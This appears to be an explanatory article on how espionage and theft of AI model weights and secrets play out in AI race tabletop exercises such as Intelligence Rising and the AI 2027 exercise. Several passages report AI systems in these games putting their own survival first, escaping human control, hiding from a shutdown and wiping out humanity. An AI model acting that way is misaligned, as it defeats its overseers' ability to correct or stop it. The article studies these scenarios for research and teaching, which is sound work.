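# Espionage and Theft in AI Strategy Games and Tabletop Exercises

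## What are AI strategy games, and who plays them?

An AI strategy game is a facilitated exercise in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems in a race to build very advanced AI. Most are tabletop exercises, in which the players meet in person or by video call, decide what the people they represent would do, and talk through a scenario that changes with each decision. A session usually takes an afternoon. Theft is an obvious move because the players are rivals and much of an AI company's lead consists of information, which an intruder can copy.

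The format comes from military wargames, which Prussia developed in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy safely (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, 2020). By the 1960s, analysts were gaming nuclear war. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants answer questions about a prompt and discuss their answers, usually without affecting the scenario. A full-scale wargame can run for a week and take a year to plan. A tabletop exercise is short, but players' decisions change the scenario, so someone has to determine their effects.

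Deciding the outcomes of players' actions is called adjudication. It usually falls to the facilitator, who also runs the session and narrates events, though larger wargames often give it to a separate group called the "white cell". When players may attempt anything they can think of, the results depend a great deal on the facilitator's own beliefs about how companies, spies and governments behave. If a player announces an attempt to bribe a rival's engineer, for example, the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether it could work and what happens next.

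### Why game a future with no track record?

No one can extrapolate from past races to superhuman AI, because there haven't been any. Avin and his co-authors argue that role-play suits this kind of problem, using conditions borrowed from earlier writers on gaming and forecasting: the outcome depends on the decisions of several parties, nobody knows the full range of choices, large organisations may have to work together, the expected changes are big, and the decision-makers are in conflict. An AI race meets all of these conditions. A lone expert can think through one government's plan, but struggles to think through how others would respond and how that government would then react.

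Some experimental evidence supports role-play as a way to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by the forecasting researchers Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when the researchers told them to imagine themselves in the other side's position. When people took on the roles and dealt with one another, the groups' decisions came much closer to what the real parties had done. The finding is a reason to prefer role-play to guesswork, but it does not show how accurate any particular AI game is. The researchers could check their predictions against real decisions, which no one can yet do for a race to advanced AI.

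People also disagree about what a wargame is supposed to find. Two writers in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, argue that wargaming is a way to study human thinking, not a search for the best strategy. If they are right, a theft in a game is evidence about what people in that role are inclined to try, but it doesn't show whether stealing was the best move available.

Many of these games are also meant to teach and, to some extent, persuade. Intelligence Rising has the largest published record of these games. Its designers class it as mainly educational, and one of their stated aims is to make very advanced AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students.

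### What is there to steal from an AI company?

The most valuable single item is usually the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model is very expensive, but anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without paying for the training.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains why model weights become more tempting to steal as models improve. It is a fictional forecast in which an American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AIs that help with AI research. Early in the story, OpenBrain's worst possible leak is of its research ideas. Once its model Agent-1 does useful research, China could work nearly 50% faster by stealing the weights. The percentage is a guess about an imaginary model, but the reasoning holds more widely. A thief can sell or study a stolen chatbot, but can use a stolen AI researcher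 to help build the next model and later ones.

A thief still needs chips to run stolen weights, and in *AI 2027* China has only about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, much of it older hardware. The stolen copy also doesn't improve unless the thief trains it further, while the owner keeps improving the original.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training a model, such as a more efficient design or a training recipe that took months of failed experiments to find. A rival who learns them can get more out of its own chips and can apply them to models that the victim has not yet built. They are also harder to protect than model weights, because stealing weights requires moving very large files out of a protected system, while an employee can memorize a method and leave with it.

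The third target is data, since a company may hold training material that no competitor has. OpenBrain, for instance, trains its models partly on its own large stock of computer code, and generates artificial examples in areas where a model is weak. A thief would not have to assemble this data, but would still have to do the training.

In the 2024 preprint of their study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that players of Intelligence Rising try to gather AI researchers, computing power and data. Of these, only data can be copied, so a team short of researchers or chips must recruit, buy or seize what it lacks.

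### Intelligence Rising

The game began in July 2017 as a free-form role-play among Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, the role-play "did not end well". Avin then developed the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and over the next two years they ran more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each.

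Those early games had almost no rules. Players picked their own roles, from presidents to corporate executives to campaigners, and did whatever they liked within the time available. The organisers asked them to be realistic, but also to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality. Players were already trying espionage, alongside acquisitions and collaborations, to get other people's information.

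Free play gave the organisers varied results but very little they could compare. So in late summer 2019 a larger group met at the Future of Humanity Institute for a five-day design workshop and turned the exercise into a structured tabletop game. A second workshop followed in February 2020. When the pandemic began, the team moved the game online and tested the first version in April 2020. In-person games resumed in 2022, and a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the game's development that year.

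The structured game has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. In the standard set-up, these are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese firm Tencent. An early version had eight players, with a president and a defence chief for each country, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each company. Later games most often had two or three people per team.

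Every team has a budget and scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence) and cyber power (the ability to hack others and to resist being hacked). Each team also has a supply of researchers, called "AI talent", to assign to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock others. For example, a general language model unlocks a commercial text-completion product that adds to the budget, or automated propaganda that adds to soft power.

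The fourth and highest level of the tree is radically transformative AI (RTAI), whose effects the designers compare to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. One form is artificial general intelligence, which in the game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work.

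At the start of each turn, teams bargain openly or in private, then withdraw to settle their plans. Each team chooses two actions, which it describes in its own words, and assigns its researchers. All teams commit before they know what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together, rolling dice and adjusting the scores. The facilitator resolves secret actions privately and narrates the public results to the whole room. The next turn begins from the updated situation.

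The designers deliberately limited each team to two actions per round, so a team that uses one on a hack has only one left for diplomacy, regulation or defence. In the version described in the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one action must be public, so each team can take only one secret action per round. The slides allow for four to six rounds of about half an hour each. CSER counts each round as two years, so a game of that length covers eight to twelve simulated years.

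A team can win by developing RTAI safely. It can also win by holding a three-point lead over every other team in budget or in any one power for a full turn, so cyber power is a route to victory as well as a tool for theft. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds RTAI without enough safety work, but none of these conditions penalises theft itself.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take a strong interest in AI risk. Existing groups arranged the rest. University courses account for seven games, think tanks or non-profits for another seven, AI companies for four and insurance companies for two. Student groups, training courses and academics make up most of the remainder, and governments are not listed as a category. At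 least 39 of the 43 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The players who decided what a president would do were therefore mostly people who already thought a good deal about AI.

### The AI Futures Project exercise and The Endgame

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise based on that scenario. Game time passes much more slowly than in Intelligence Rising. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part in one session, describes a dozen people around a conference table playing 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months. One participant played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety.

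Adler played the AI. At the start he rolled dice to determine the AI's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably behave as its makers intend. The roll gave him an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if forced to choose. The AI was supposed to become far cleverer than Adler, and he concedes that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans than he did.

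The organisers have since moved the starting point. In the 2026 announcement of a Montréal session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the game starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can code as well as its best engineers. The roles include the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. The session takes three to four hours.

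Two differences from Intelligence Rising matter for espionage. First, each round covers one to three months, so players can plan a theft, see the victim react and try again in the time covered by a single turn of the older game. Second, a person plays the AI, so besides being stolen, the AI can help a thief or try to escape from its owner's systems.

The Endgame, designed by D. Scott Phoenix, is bigger and looser. In a trial in Berkeley, California, about 40 people played in factions such as OpenAI, the US and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI. They made deals and declared actions over three rounds, and a game master decided the results. The rules did not track money, chips or staff, so factions were limited mainly by what their players could think of and what the game master would accept.

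### Open games and crisis exercises

All three of these are open games, in which players decide whether to hack or steal from a rival. In other exercises, the organisers write an attack or a dangerous new model into the scenario, and the players have to respond. Governments and the think tanks that advise them often prefer this format because it lets officials rehearse their response to a crisis.

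The research organisation RAND has run several AI strategy games. Its *Infinite Potential* reports on a series called "Day After AGI", in which players face a crisis already under way, and its *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which participants faced AI-enabled cyberattacks. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), members of the US House of Representatives had to deal with signs of a coming Chinese cyberattack, with an AI agent playing Beijing.

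An open game can show how readily people in a race turn to theft. In a crisis exercise, the organisers decide on the hack in advance, so it can't show this, but it gives a closer look at what the victims do afterwards. Some games combine the two formats. In an earlier version of the AI Futures Project exercise, the scenario began in April 2027 with China already holding stolen American weights, so the organisers had scripted the first theft and left any others to the players.

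## How do the rules decide whether a theft succeeds?

Whether a hack succeeds in Intelligence Rising depends on both sides' cyber power, the dice and the facilitator's judgement. The designers have published general rules for actions but no formula for theft. Avin and colleagues describe dice rolls only for AI research, where a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts on a project. The other details about hacking come from the player slides and from what the facilitators later wrote about their games.

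### One theft, step by step

In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Chinese government secretly breaks into Alphabet's systems to monitor its AI research and copy some of it. China's players agree on the plan in private and use one of their two actions for the round on it. The game has no list of permitted hacks, so the plan can be as simple or as elaborate as they like.

Players also have to declare an operation secret before they commit to it. In one online game, the player running Alphabet wanted to hide a research project on human-level decision-making. The player didn't understand how secret moves worked and assigned the researchers openly. It was then too late to make the move secret, and China responded by attacking Alphabet's headquarters and servers.

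Nothing stops China's players from using their other, public action to propose a treaty with the country whose company they are hacking.

Because all the teams commit to their actions at the same time, Alphabet's players can't respond to this hack until the next round. If they expected an attack, they could have used an action on defence. Otherwise they rely on the cyber power they already have. They can also keep their research secret, which doesn't use up an action because teams assign researchers separately from actions. China may then have to hack Alphabet just to find out whether it has anything worth stealing.

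Once every team has committed, the facilitator resolves the hack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention "opposed" checks, in which both sides' scores matter, for disputes such as a company's legal fight against nationalisation. A hack fits the same pattern, with cyber power in place of soft power. According to the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. If one success were enough, a team would succeed 33% of the time with one die, 56% with two and 70% with three. But the slides don't specify how many dice an action gets or how many successes it needs, so the facilitator has a lot of room to make a hack easy or hard.

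If China rolls well, it gets into Alphabet's systems, but the facilitator still has to decide how much China copied and whether Alphabet noticed the hack and could tell who was responsible. The facilitator tells China the result in private, and tells Alphabet about the hack only if the facilitator thinks Alphabet would have detected something. An undetected hack stays out of the public account of the round. In the early free-form games, facilitators revealed everything hidden in a debrief at the end, so a victim might learn of a theft only when it was too late to respond.

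Cyber power covers only hacking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues link bribery and other traditional espionage to soft and hard power, so a company with excellent computer security can still lose its secrets through an employee.

### How teams build up cyber power

Teams can raise their cyber power by spending part of their budget on it or through AI research. The technology tree includes automated vulnerability discovery, software that finds security flaws in other software, and an autonomous cyber weapon, which can attack without a human operator. Both raise cyber power much as automated propaganda raises soft power, though the designers haven't published the size of the bonus.

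Teams use the same score for attack and defence, so a single advance improves both. But researchers building cyber tools are not working on RTAI, and a company that assigns all its researchers to RTAI can end up with the best AI in the game and weak protection for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it surprisingly common, late in the game, for one side to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power.

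A government can also raise its score by taking over a company. In one of the study's examples, China nationalises Baidu, which replaces Tencent in some games, and gains a decisive cyber advantage. Nationalising a company is harder for the United States, because the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or an opposed check for the company's lawyers. This gives China a fairly dependable way to improve its hacking that the US team lacks. Facilitators differed somewhat in how they handled nationalisation, so the same move could help a team more in one game than in another.

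Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that teams can often build up cyber power through secret actions, while they inevitably build up hard power in public. Rivals may therefore not see a cyber advantage coming. In the online game where Alphabet failed to hide its research, an experienced player ran China and put large resources into secret moves from the first round. China rolled badly in the first two rounds, but the recurring benefits of those moves still gave it a powerful cyber advantage.

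Players can also bargain over cyber power. In the same game, a draft treaty required China to sign a no-hacking agreement and give up one point of cyber power. China's player left that line out of the amended version, and the American player signed it without noticing the omission.

### An illustration of the odds

This invented example, which is not the published rule, shows how scores and dice can work together. Each side rolls one six-sided die and adds its cyber power. The theft succeeds if the attacker's total is higher, and ties go to the defender.

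If the attacker has 6 points of cyber power and the defender has 4, the attack fails only when the defender's die is at least two higher than the attacker's. That happens in 10 of the 36 possible rolls of two dice, so the attack succeeds 72% of the time.

If the victim and its government use an action to pool their cyber power, their defence rises to 6. The attacker must then roll the higher die, which happens in 15 of the 36 cases (42%). Pooling helps a good deal, but the attacker can try again next round, or an ally can attack in the same round. With two independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (21/36)², or 66%, so the second attempt offsets most of the gain from pooling. With three attempts, the chance is 80%.

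| Attacker's score minus defender's | Success in one attempt | At least one success in two | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 17% | 31% | 42% |
| 0 | 42% | 66% | 80% |
| +1 | 58% | 83% | 93% |
| +2 | 72% | 92% | 98% |
| +3 | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

The defender has to stop every attempt, because nobody can take back a copied model. A defender with a two-point lead has a 42% chance of losing the model over three attempts, the same chance an equally matched defender has in one. A team that used its one secret action each round on the same target would succeed at least once in 96% of six-round games against an equal defence.

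Those figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they might not be in a real game. Once the facilitator has ruled that Alphabet caught an intruder, Alphabet's players can use their next action on defence, and the facilitator may make the next attempt harder. A failed hack is therefore much less of a setback for the thief if nobody notices it.

As in the illustration, an attack in the real game can still succeed on a dice roll even when pooling closes the gap in cyber power, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

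### Games without scores or dice

In the free-form games that preceded Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. According to CSER, codifying powers, resources and how actions work made the exercise more consistent and reduced the expertise needed to run it. Players who know the scores can also estimate a theft's chances before spending an action, instead of having to guess what the facilitator will find plausible.

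The Endgame relies on that kind of ruling. China's players can declare a cyberattack on the United States, and the game master rules on it. With no scores or budgets to limit them, players in the Berkeley trial were unsure what the game master would allow, or whether they could take two large actions at once.

The light rules made the game quick to teach, but a game designer who took part thought they let factions do too much for the simulation to be useful. The designer proposed that actions draw on five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. A hack would then use people or money that the team could otherwise have put into its own models.

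In Contrary Sim, a game inspired by *AI 2027*, an AI game master decides the outcomes. Contrary Sim's *Contrary Research Retreat* describes a version in which five teams play six rounds, each covering about six months. The teams represent the US government, China, the leading company OpenBrain, a safety-focused rival called Prometheus, and a coalition of the European Union, Britain and their allies. Each team privately submits one to three actions per round. The game master then processes all the actions together, narrates the results and updates the teams' scores.

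The game has no dice, and its designers promise that luck plays no part. Players still can't predict whether a hack will succeed, because they can't see how the AI will weigh their plan against everyone else's. They have to write a convincing plan, much as they would for a human game master. Language models can also make bookkeeping errors. In another simulation with AI judges, older models struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce resource limits, but newer models solved this problem.

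War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a teaching wargame in which AI had a smaller role. The teachers discussed the students' moves themselves and used a language model to add detail to the results. One teacher briefed the students on the main outcomes immediately, and a detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later. If a game resolved thefts this way, a person could still reject an implausible result before the players acted on it.

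### What makes theft cheap or dear?

The most basic thing a team gives up to attempt a theft is the action itself. In Intelligence Rising, a team can take only four to six secret actions per game. In the illustration above, a thief facing an equal defence needs an average of 2.4 attempts for each success, which is more than half the secret actions in a four-round game. Against a defender two points weaker, it needs about 1.4. A team in Contrary Sim can submit up to 18 actions over a full game, all of them secret until the AI game master reveals the results. In The Endgame, a team can declare a cyberattack without giving up anything in particular.

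A thief also risks getting caught. The published rules of Intelligence Rising set no fixed chance of detection, so a thief has to guess how suspicious the facilitator will make the victim. In Contrary Sim, the victim may get a clue, because teams see how their own scores have changed after each round. One of OpenBrain's scores compares its models with everyone else's, so if China steals a model, OpenBrain's players could see that score fall without knowing why.

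Intelligence Rising has no set penalty for getting caught, but hostile acts between the United States and China can reduce global stability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example in which stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, partly because of such acts. All four teams lose if stability reaches zero, but this is a weak deterrent while stability is high, because every team bears the damage and the thief keeps the stolen research.

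In Contrary Sim, China's players have to decide whether stealing the weights of OpenBrain's model is worth the risk to China's reputation. Their briefing, *People's Republic of China*, calls a successful theft "the intelligence coup of the century" and warns that getting caught "would be catastrophic". China has four scores, and the highest combined score wins the game. Theft can raise its "Compute Parity" score, which starts at 35 and means that China has effectively closed the gap once it reaches 70. Exposure would damage China's international standing, and "Global Influence" is another of the four scores.

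Defending against theft also involves trade-offs. Contrary Sim's company briefing, *OpenBrain*, starts the company with security designed to stop amateurs, not governments, and says it probably has Chinese spies on its staff. Government security requirements that push out non-citizens reduce the company's "Talent Retention" score, so its players could reasonably accept some risk of theft to avoid losing researchers. In Intelligence Rising, improving defence usually just uses up an action.

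The value of a theft also depends on whether the thief needs computing power to use what it stole. The standard version of Intelligence Rising combines researchers, data and computing power in one measure of research capacity. A thief with little capacity will still be slow to build on a stolen advance, but the game doesn't count chips separately, so it can't show whether the thief could run a stolen model. The facilitators added a way to track computing power after a participant asked for it. In The Endgame, stolen weights are as useful to a team without data centres as to one with plenty, unless the game master objects.

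In Contrary Sim, the AI game master decides how far a stolen model makes up for missing chips. According to China's briefing, its stockpile of chips will run out in about two years, roughly the length of the game. But stealing model weights counts towards the Compute Parity score, as do chip production and more efficient algorithms. Despite its name, the score measures how close China is to matching American AI capability.

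Organisers can also avoid these calculations by writing the theft into the scenario. In Contrary Sim's opening timeline, China steals model weights in a two-hour cyberattack in early 2027. Players can change the course of events, so theft is both part of the expected story and a move they can choose. China's players hardly have to think of it themselves, since they can read about the attack in the timeline and learn from their briefing that they already have agents in American AI companies.

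Players have no such choice in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, which is part of its "Day After AGI" series and was run four times. They act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the US president's senior security advisers, and recommend a response to a cyberattack that the organisers have scripted. Because the attack is scripted, it always succeeds and no player has to use an action on it. The organisers also choose in advance what the attackers achieve and when the victims find out, whereas a facilitator of Intelligence Rising would have to work these out during play.

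## Which espionage moves do players make?

When players choose their own moves, they spy mostly by hacking. They also bribe employees, sabotage research and join allies in attacking a shared rival. The fullest list comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who give examples of the patterns they saw in Intelligence Rising. The list shows what players typically try, but not which game each example comes from or how the move turned out.

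### Hacking to watch and to copy

When the Chinese government secretly hacks Alphabet to monitor its research and copy some of it, the monitoring is useful even if China can't build on anything it copies. China's players need to bargain or attack soon if Alphabet is about to reach RTAI, but they can spend their actions on something else if Alphabet is stuck.

The facilitators say only that China takes "research artefacts", though a real thief would have to be more specific about the target. Elsewhere, they treat stolen research secrets as the game's counterpart to model weights.

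Governments hack more often than companies, but hacking by companies is also common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't explain the difference. Players may find it easier to picture a spy agency breaking into a company than another company doing so. Companies can also get a competitor's expertise lawfully by hiring its staff.

### Bribes, job offers and leaks

In the facilitators' example of traditional espionage, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals who work at Western AI companies to reveal secret research. The choice of targets reflects what players and facilitators expect China to do. It isn't evidence that real Chinese employees would take a bribe, or that they are more likely than their colleagues to take one.

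In Contrary Sim, China's players start with spies already in place. Their briefing from Contrary Research also says China is willing to take risks "that democracies cannot". Players who use those spies are partly following their instructions. A bribe in Intelligence Rising is better evidence of what people try unprompted, because players there have to think of the move themselves.

Technology companies in Intelligence Rising often use their actions to recruit AI researchers or poach them from competitors. One of Contrary Sim's sample moves is to try to recruit three senior researchers from OpenBrain with $10 million signing bonuses. Poaching isn't theft, but a researcher who changes jobs may bring unpublished methods from the old employer. In Intelligence Rising, poaching mainly moves research capacity from one team to another.

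Another sample move in Contrary Sim is to leak internal safety concerns to the *Washington Post* so that regulators step in. The leak gives rivals no technology, but it could slow the company down. Both moves come from suggestions in the rules, not from records of what players did.

### Sabotaging research

Players of Intelligence Rising also use cyber power to damage a rival's research, starting early in the game. Sabotage gives the attacker no new technology, but in a race, slowing the leader can be enough. It also suits a team with too few researchers or chips to make much use of a stolen model.

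*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states might respond to a rival's bid for dominance through AI, describes how a state could sabotage the rival's AI project. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Insiders can then tamper with the model's weights, its training data or the factories that make its chips, while hackers quietly degrade the training so that the model performs poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If quiet methods aren't enough, the attacker can target a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, which the victim is bound to notice.

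Quiet sabotage is easier to mistake for an ordinary failure than a power cut is. Training runs sometimes produce disappointing results without any interference, so the victim may blame its own engineers and spend months looking for an error that doesn't exist.

An AI agent playing Beijing used a related method in the CSIS exercise with members of Congress, which simulated a crisis over Taiwan. It began by disrupting ports on the American West Coast. By the third move it was attacking the software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, including the data the software relies on. The ports and railways could keep running while their managers worked from false information. The target was military logistics, not an AI company, and CSIS describes no theft of a model.

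Late in a game of Intelligence Rising, a team may attack a rival's project to stop it or to copy its technology. In one of the facilitators' examples, China and Tencent learn from published research or by spying that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project, or to be in a position to copy the technology if Alphabet succeeds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify this as "bad losers" behavior, in which a bloc in second place attacks to keep the leader from reaching RTAI, and American blocs do it too.

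The example shows how one kind of spying leads to another. China and Tencent need to know about Alphabet's project before they can attack it, and they may have learned about it from an early hack that copied nothing of value. Once they have access to the company's systems, they can wait and see whether the project is worth stealing or has to be stopped.

### Joint operations

In another example, the US government, with help from Microsoft, hacks a secret Tencent project to develop and deploy RTAI. The facilitators don't specify whether the Americans want to copy the project or wreck it. Either way, a government and a company have good reason to work together, because the government has intelligence agencies and the company's researchers can tell which of Tencent's files matter.

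Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that China and its company usually act as one team. The players for both spend most turns at the same table planning actions together, although nobody tells them to and the facilitators present them as separate teams. They therefore need little negotiation to agree on a joint hack.

The US government has to work harder for the same help. Its players spend the early turns trying to persuade American companies to join forces, and the companies often want something in return, such as favourable regulation. Some of these deals are secret. American companies tend to object to developing autonomous weapons, but they often do the research in secret as part of a deal with the government.

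American companies also hide their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies do. Microsoft's players might help US officials hack Tencent while hiding a project from those officials. This gives the US government a reason to watch its own companies, although the facilitators' examples of espionage all involve targets in another country.

### Why secret research invites spying

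Teams have good reasons to hide their work. When all research is public, the technology companies almost always end up racing to advance. A published breakthrough can also lead several companies to build RTAI at once, including some that did none of the original research. Tencent can avoid helping its rivals this way by keeping its project secret.

But if Tencent hides its project, the American players can't tell whether it is years from RTAI or about to deploy it. They can guess, or they can hack Tencent and find out. They may lose the race without warning if they wrongly guess that Tencent is far behind, and if they wrongly guess that it is close, they may cut corners on safety or attack a project that was making little progress.

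Secrecy also takes away the lawful ways of keeping up with rivals. If Tencent keeps a method secret instead of publishing it, Alphabet's researchers would have to steal it to learn from it. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, once research is secret, a team's chance of winning often depends on whether it can hack its rivals or keep them out.

Spying can increase the suspicion that led to it. If Tencent's players discover an American hack, they have reason to hide more of their work, which leaves the Americans with less public information and more reason to try again. A team with nothing to hide can also become a target, because outsiders can't easily tell a company that has made no progress from one that has stopped publishing.

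### Promises in public, cheating in private

In most games of Intelligence Rising, teams use underhanded tactics in their private actions while claiming to behave well and condemning others for unethical conduct. Teams also deceive each other about research agreements. In the facilitators' example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is finished, then continues in secret. If the other signatories believe Microsoft, they slow down while it keeps going. If they doubt it, they have a reason to hack the company to check whether it is complying. The same hack could be used to enforce the treaty or to steal the research, and Microsoft's players could not tell which the intruder intended.

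Facilitators can use an optional rule, the defection check, to test whether teams keep such agreements. It applies when the United States and China lead a treaty on AI and the companies support it. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verifying compliance. Only a few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. When one does, at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity usually defects.

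It makes sense that a strong research team would be the one to cheat. A team near the front might win the game by continuing its research in secret while its rivals have stopped, but a team with few researchers gains little, because it is unlikely to reach RTAI anyway.

The check may also encourage the cheating it measures. A facilitator who privately asks every team whether it wants to defect suggests the idea to players who might not have thought of it, and saying yes takes only a moment. A real company would have to keep a large project going for months without inspectors noticing or an employee talking. On the other hand, players could have made cheating harder through rigorous audits of the companies, which teams rarely make a priority.

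Gruetzemacher and colleagues say deception is to be expected in an implicitly zero-sum game, where one team's gain is another's loss. But all four teams can lose together, so they have some reason to be honest with one another about safety.

That shared interest has little effect on what players do near the end of the game. The players running companies spend a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety is, then cut corners on it as they approach RTAI. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the choice to wait because of safety concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team chose to wait, although many of the players had backgrounds that made them aware of the risks.

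### Why do players hack instead of using force?

The facilitators have the impression that participants in many of their games see hacking as breaking fewer norms than military force. A player who would hesitate to bomb an American data centre may hack it without much thought. Real governments routinely spy on one another, so a hack can feel like ordinary statecraft.

Cyber power also has the advantage that rivals often can't see it growing, as they can with an army. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use both points to explain why a cyber build-up can be more destabilising than a military one. The paper doesn't present these as players' own reasons, but both are plausible reasons for a player to prefer hacking.

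The most practical reason is that using force doesn't give the attacker a copy of the technology. If China destroys Alphabet's data centres, it slows Alphabet down but learns nothing about how to build RTAI. Military conflict can also kill or scatter researchers, destroy safety work and push the survivors to deploy whatever they have.

When players want something they can't copy, they may use force instead. Military force seldom plays a major part before the endgame, and when it does, the dispute is usually over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against the island mainly for computing power, and its players used the military to seize the chip factories. This set Western companies back a long way, and China sometimes gained computing power by restarting production.

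Near the end of a game, a bloc that is about to lose may also use force to slow the leader. In one session of the AI Futures Project exercise, players destroyed much of the world's computing power with non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres.

This is close to the order that *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts for real states. They would begin with espionage, move to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and consider missiles only if those failed, though physical attacks on data centres would probably be unnecessary. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many players already follow debates about AI strategy and may have picked up the same ideas there.

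Another attraction of hacking is that the victim may not know what the attack means. In the CSIS exercise, port disruptions lasting three to five days forced Washington to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one. CSIS concludes that Beijing could slow an American mobilisation this way "while preserving ambiguity". However, the exercise can't show that Beijing would choose hacking over force, because the AI agent could spend its resources only on cyber targets and related ones such as misinformation.

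The preference for hacking in Intelligence Rising may come partly from the game format. Players don't risk prison for hacking, and everyone in the room sees an invasion.

### Accounts of other sessions

Press reports and players' own accounts describe few thefts. For TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Billy Perrigo watched 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers play Intelligence Rising in Paris in 2025. The American team banned all chip exports to China, an open move that had the same aim as sabotage, to hold China back. The moderator announced that the ban had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

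By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had spent anything that turn on safety research. One team then deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control and eventually wiped out humanity. Perrigo mentions no theft or spying by the players, and the only hacking he describes is the AI's. The players may have made secret moves that he didn't see or chose to leave out.

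*Seeing the future of AI*, a 2025 Axios article based partly on an interview with Gruetzemacher, mentions that governments sometimes turn to military action when they fall behind, but doesn't mention theft. *AGI development role-playing game* doesn't mention theft either. It is a player's write-up of a variant with an extra team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each team has goals and weaknesses it must hide from the others, so there is plenty to spy on, but the write-up covers the rules and not what the teams did.

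White House officials have also played out the AI race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 in which officials played American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether any player stole a model.

In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, held a wargame in Warsaw on artificial general intelligence and animal welfare. The organisation adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners, funders and the media. The game's scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

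Sentient Futures reports no theft of a model. The closest thing to espionage was a failed undercover investigation by animal advocates in China. Campaigners also organised a strike by vegan employees at a large AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strikers had the kind of inside position a spy would want, but they withheld their work rather than passing on secrets.

The strike succeeded only briefly. Once American companies had developed artificial general intelligence, they no longer needed the striking employees, and the US government ordered their dismissal. Replacing researchers with AI could also make it harder to steal secrets through insiders, because rivals would have fewer people to bribe.

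The absence of theft in Warsaw is a little surprising, because the players didn't limit themselves to animal issues. They tightened chip export controls, agreed a pause in AI development that soon collapsed, and edged towards a world war. The organisers said that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

A model can also escape without being stolen. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which an AI openly turned against its makers. The players shut down AI systems around the world and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers, and most players agreed afterwards that it would probably have outmanoeuvred them. The participant mentions no theft by a human player.

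## How often does theft happen in play?

Theft is common in Intelligence Rising, but nobody has published a count. The best evidence is one sentence from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who write that the exfiltration of model weights or the theft of algorithmic secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games". Their 43 games add up to almost 200 hours of play. The claim is based mainly on the memories of the three people who ran those games.

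### How the facilitators pooled their memories

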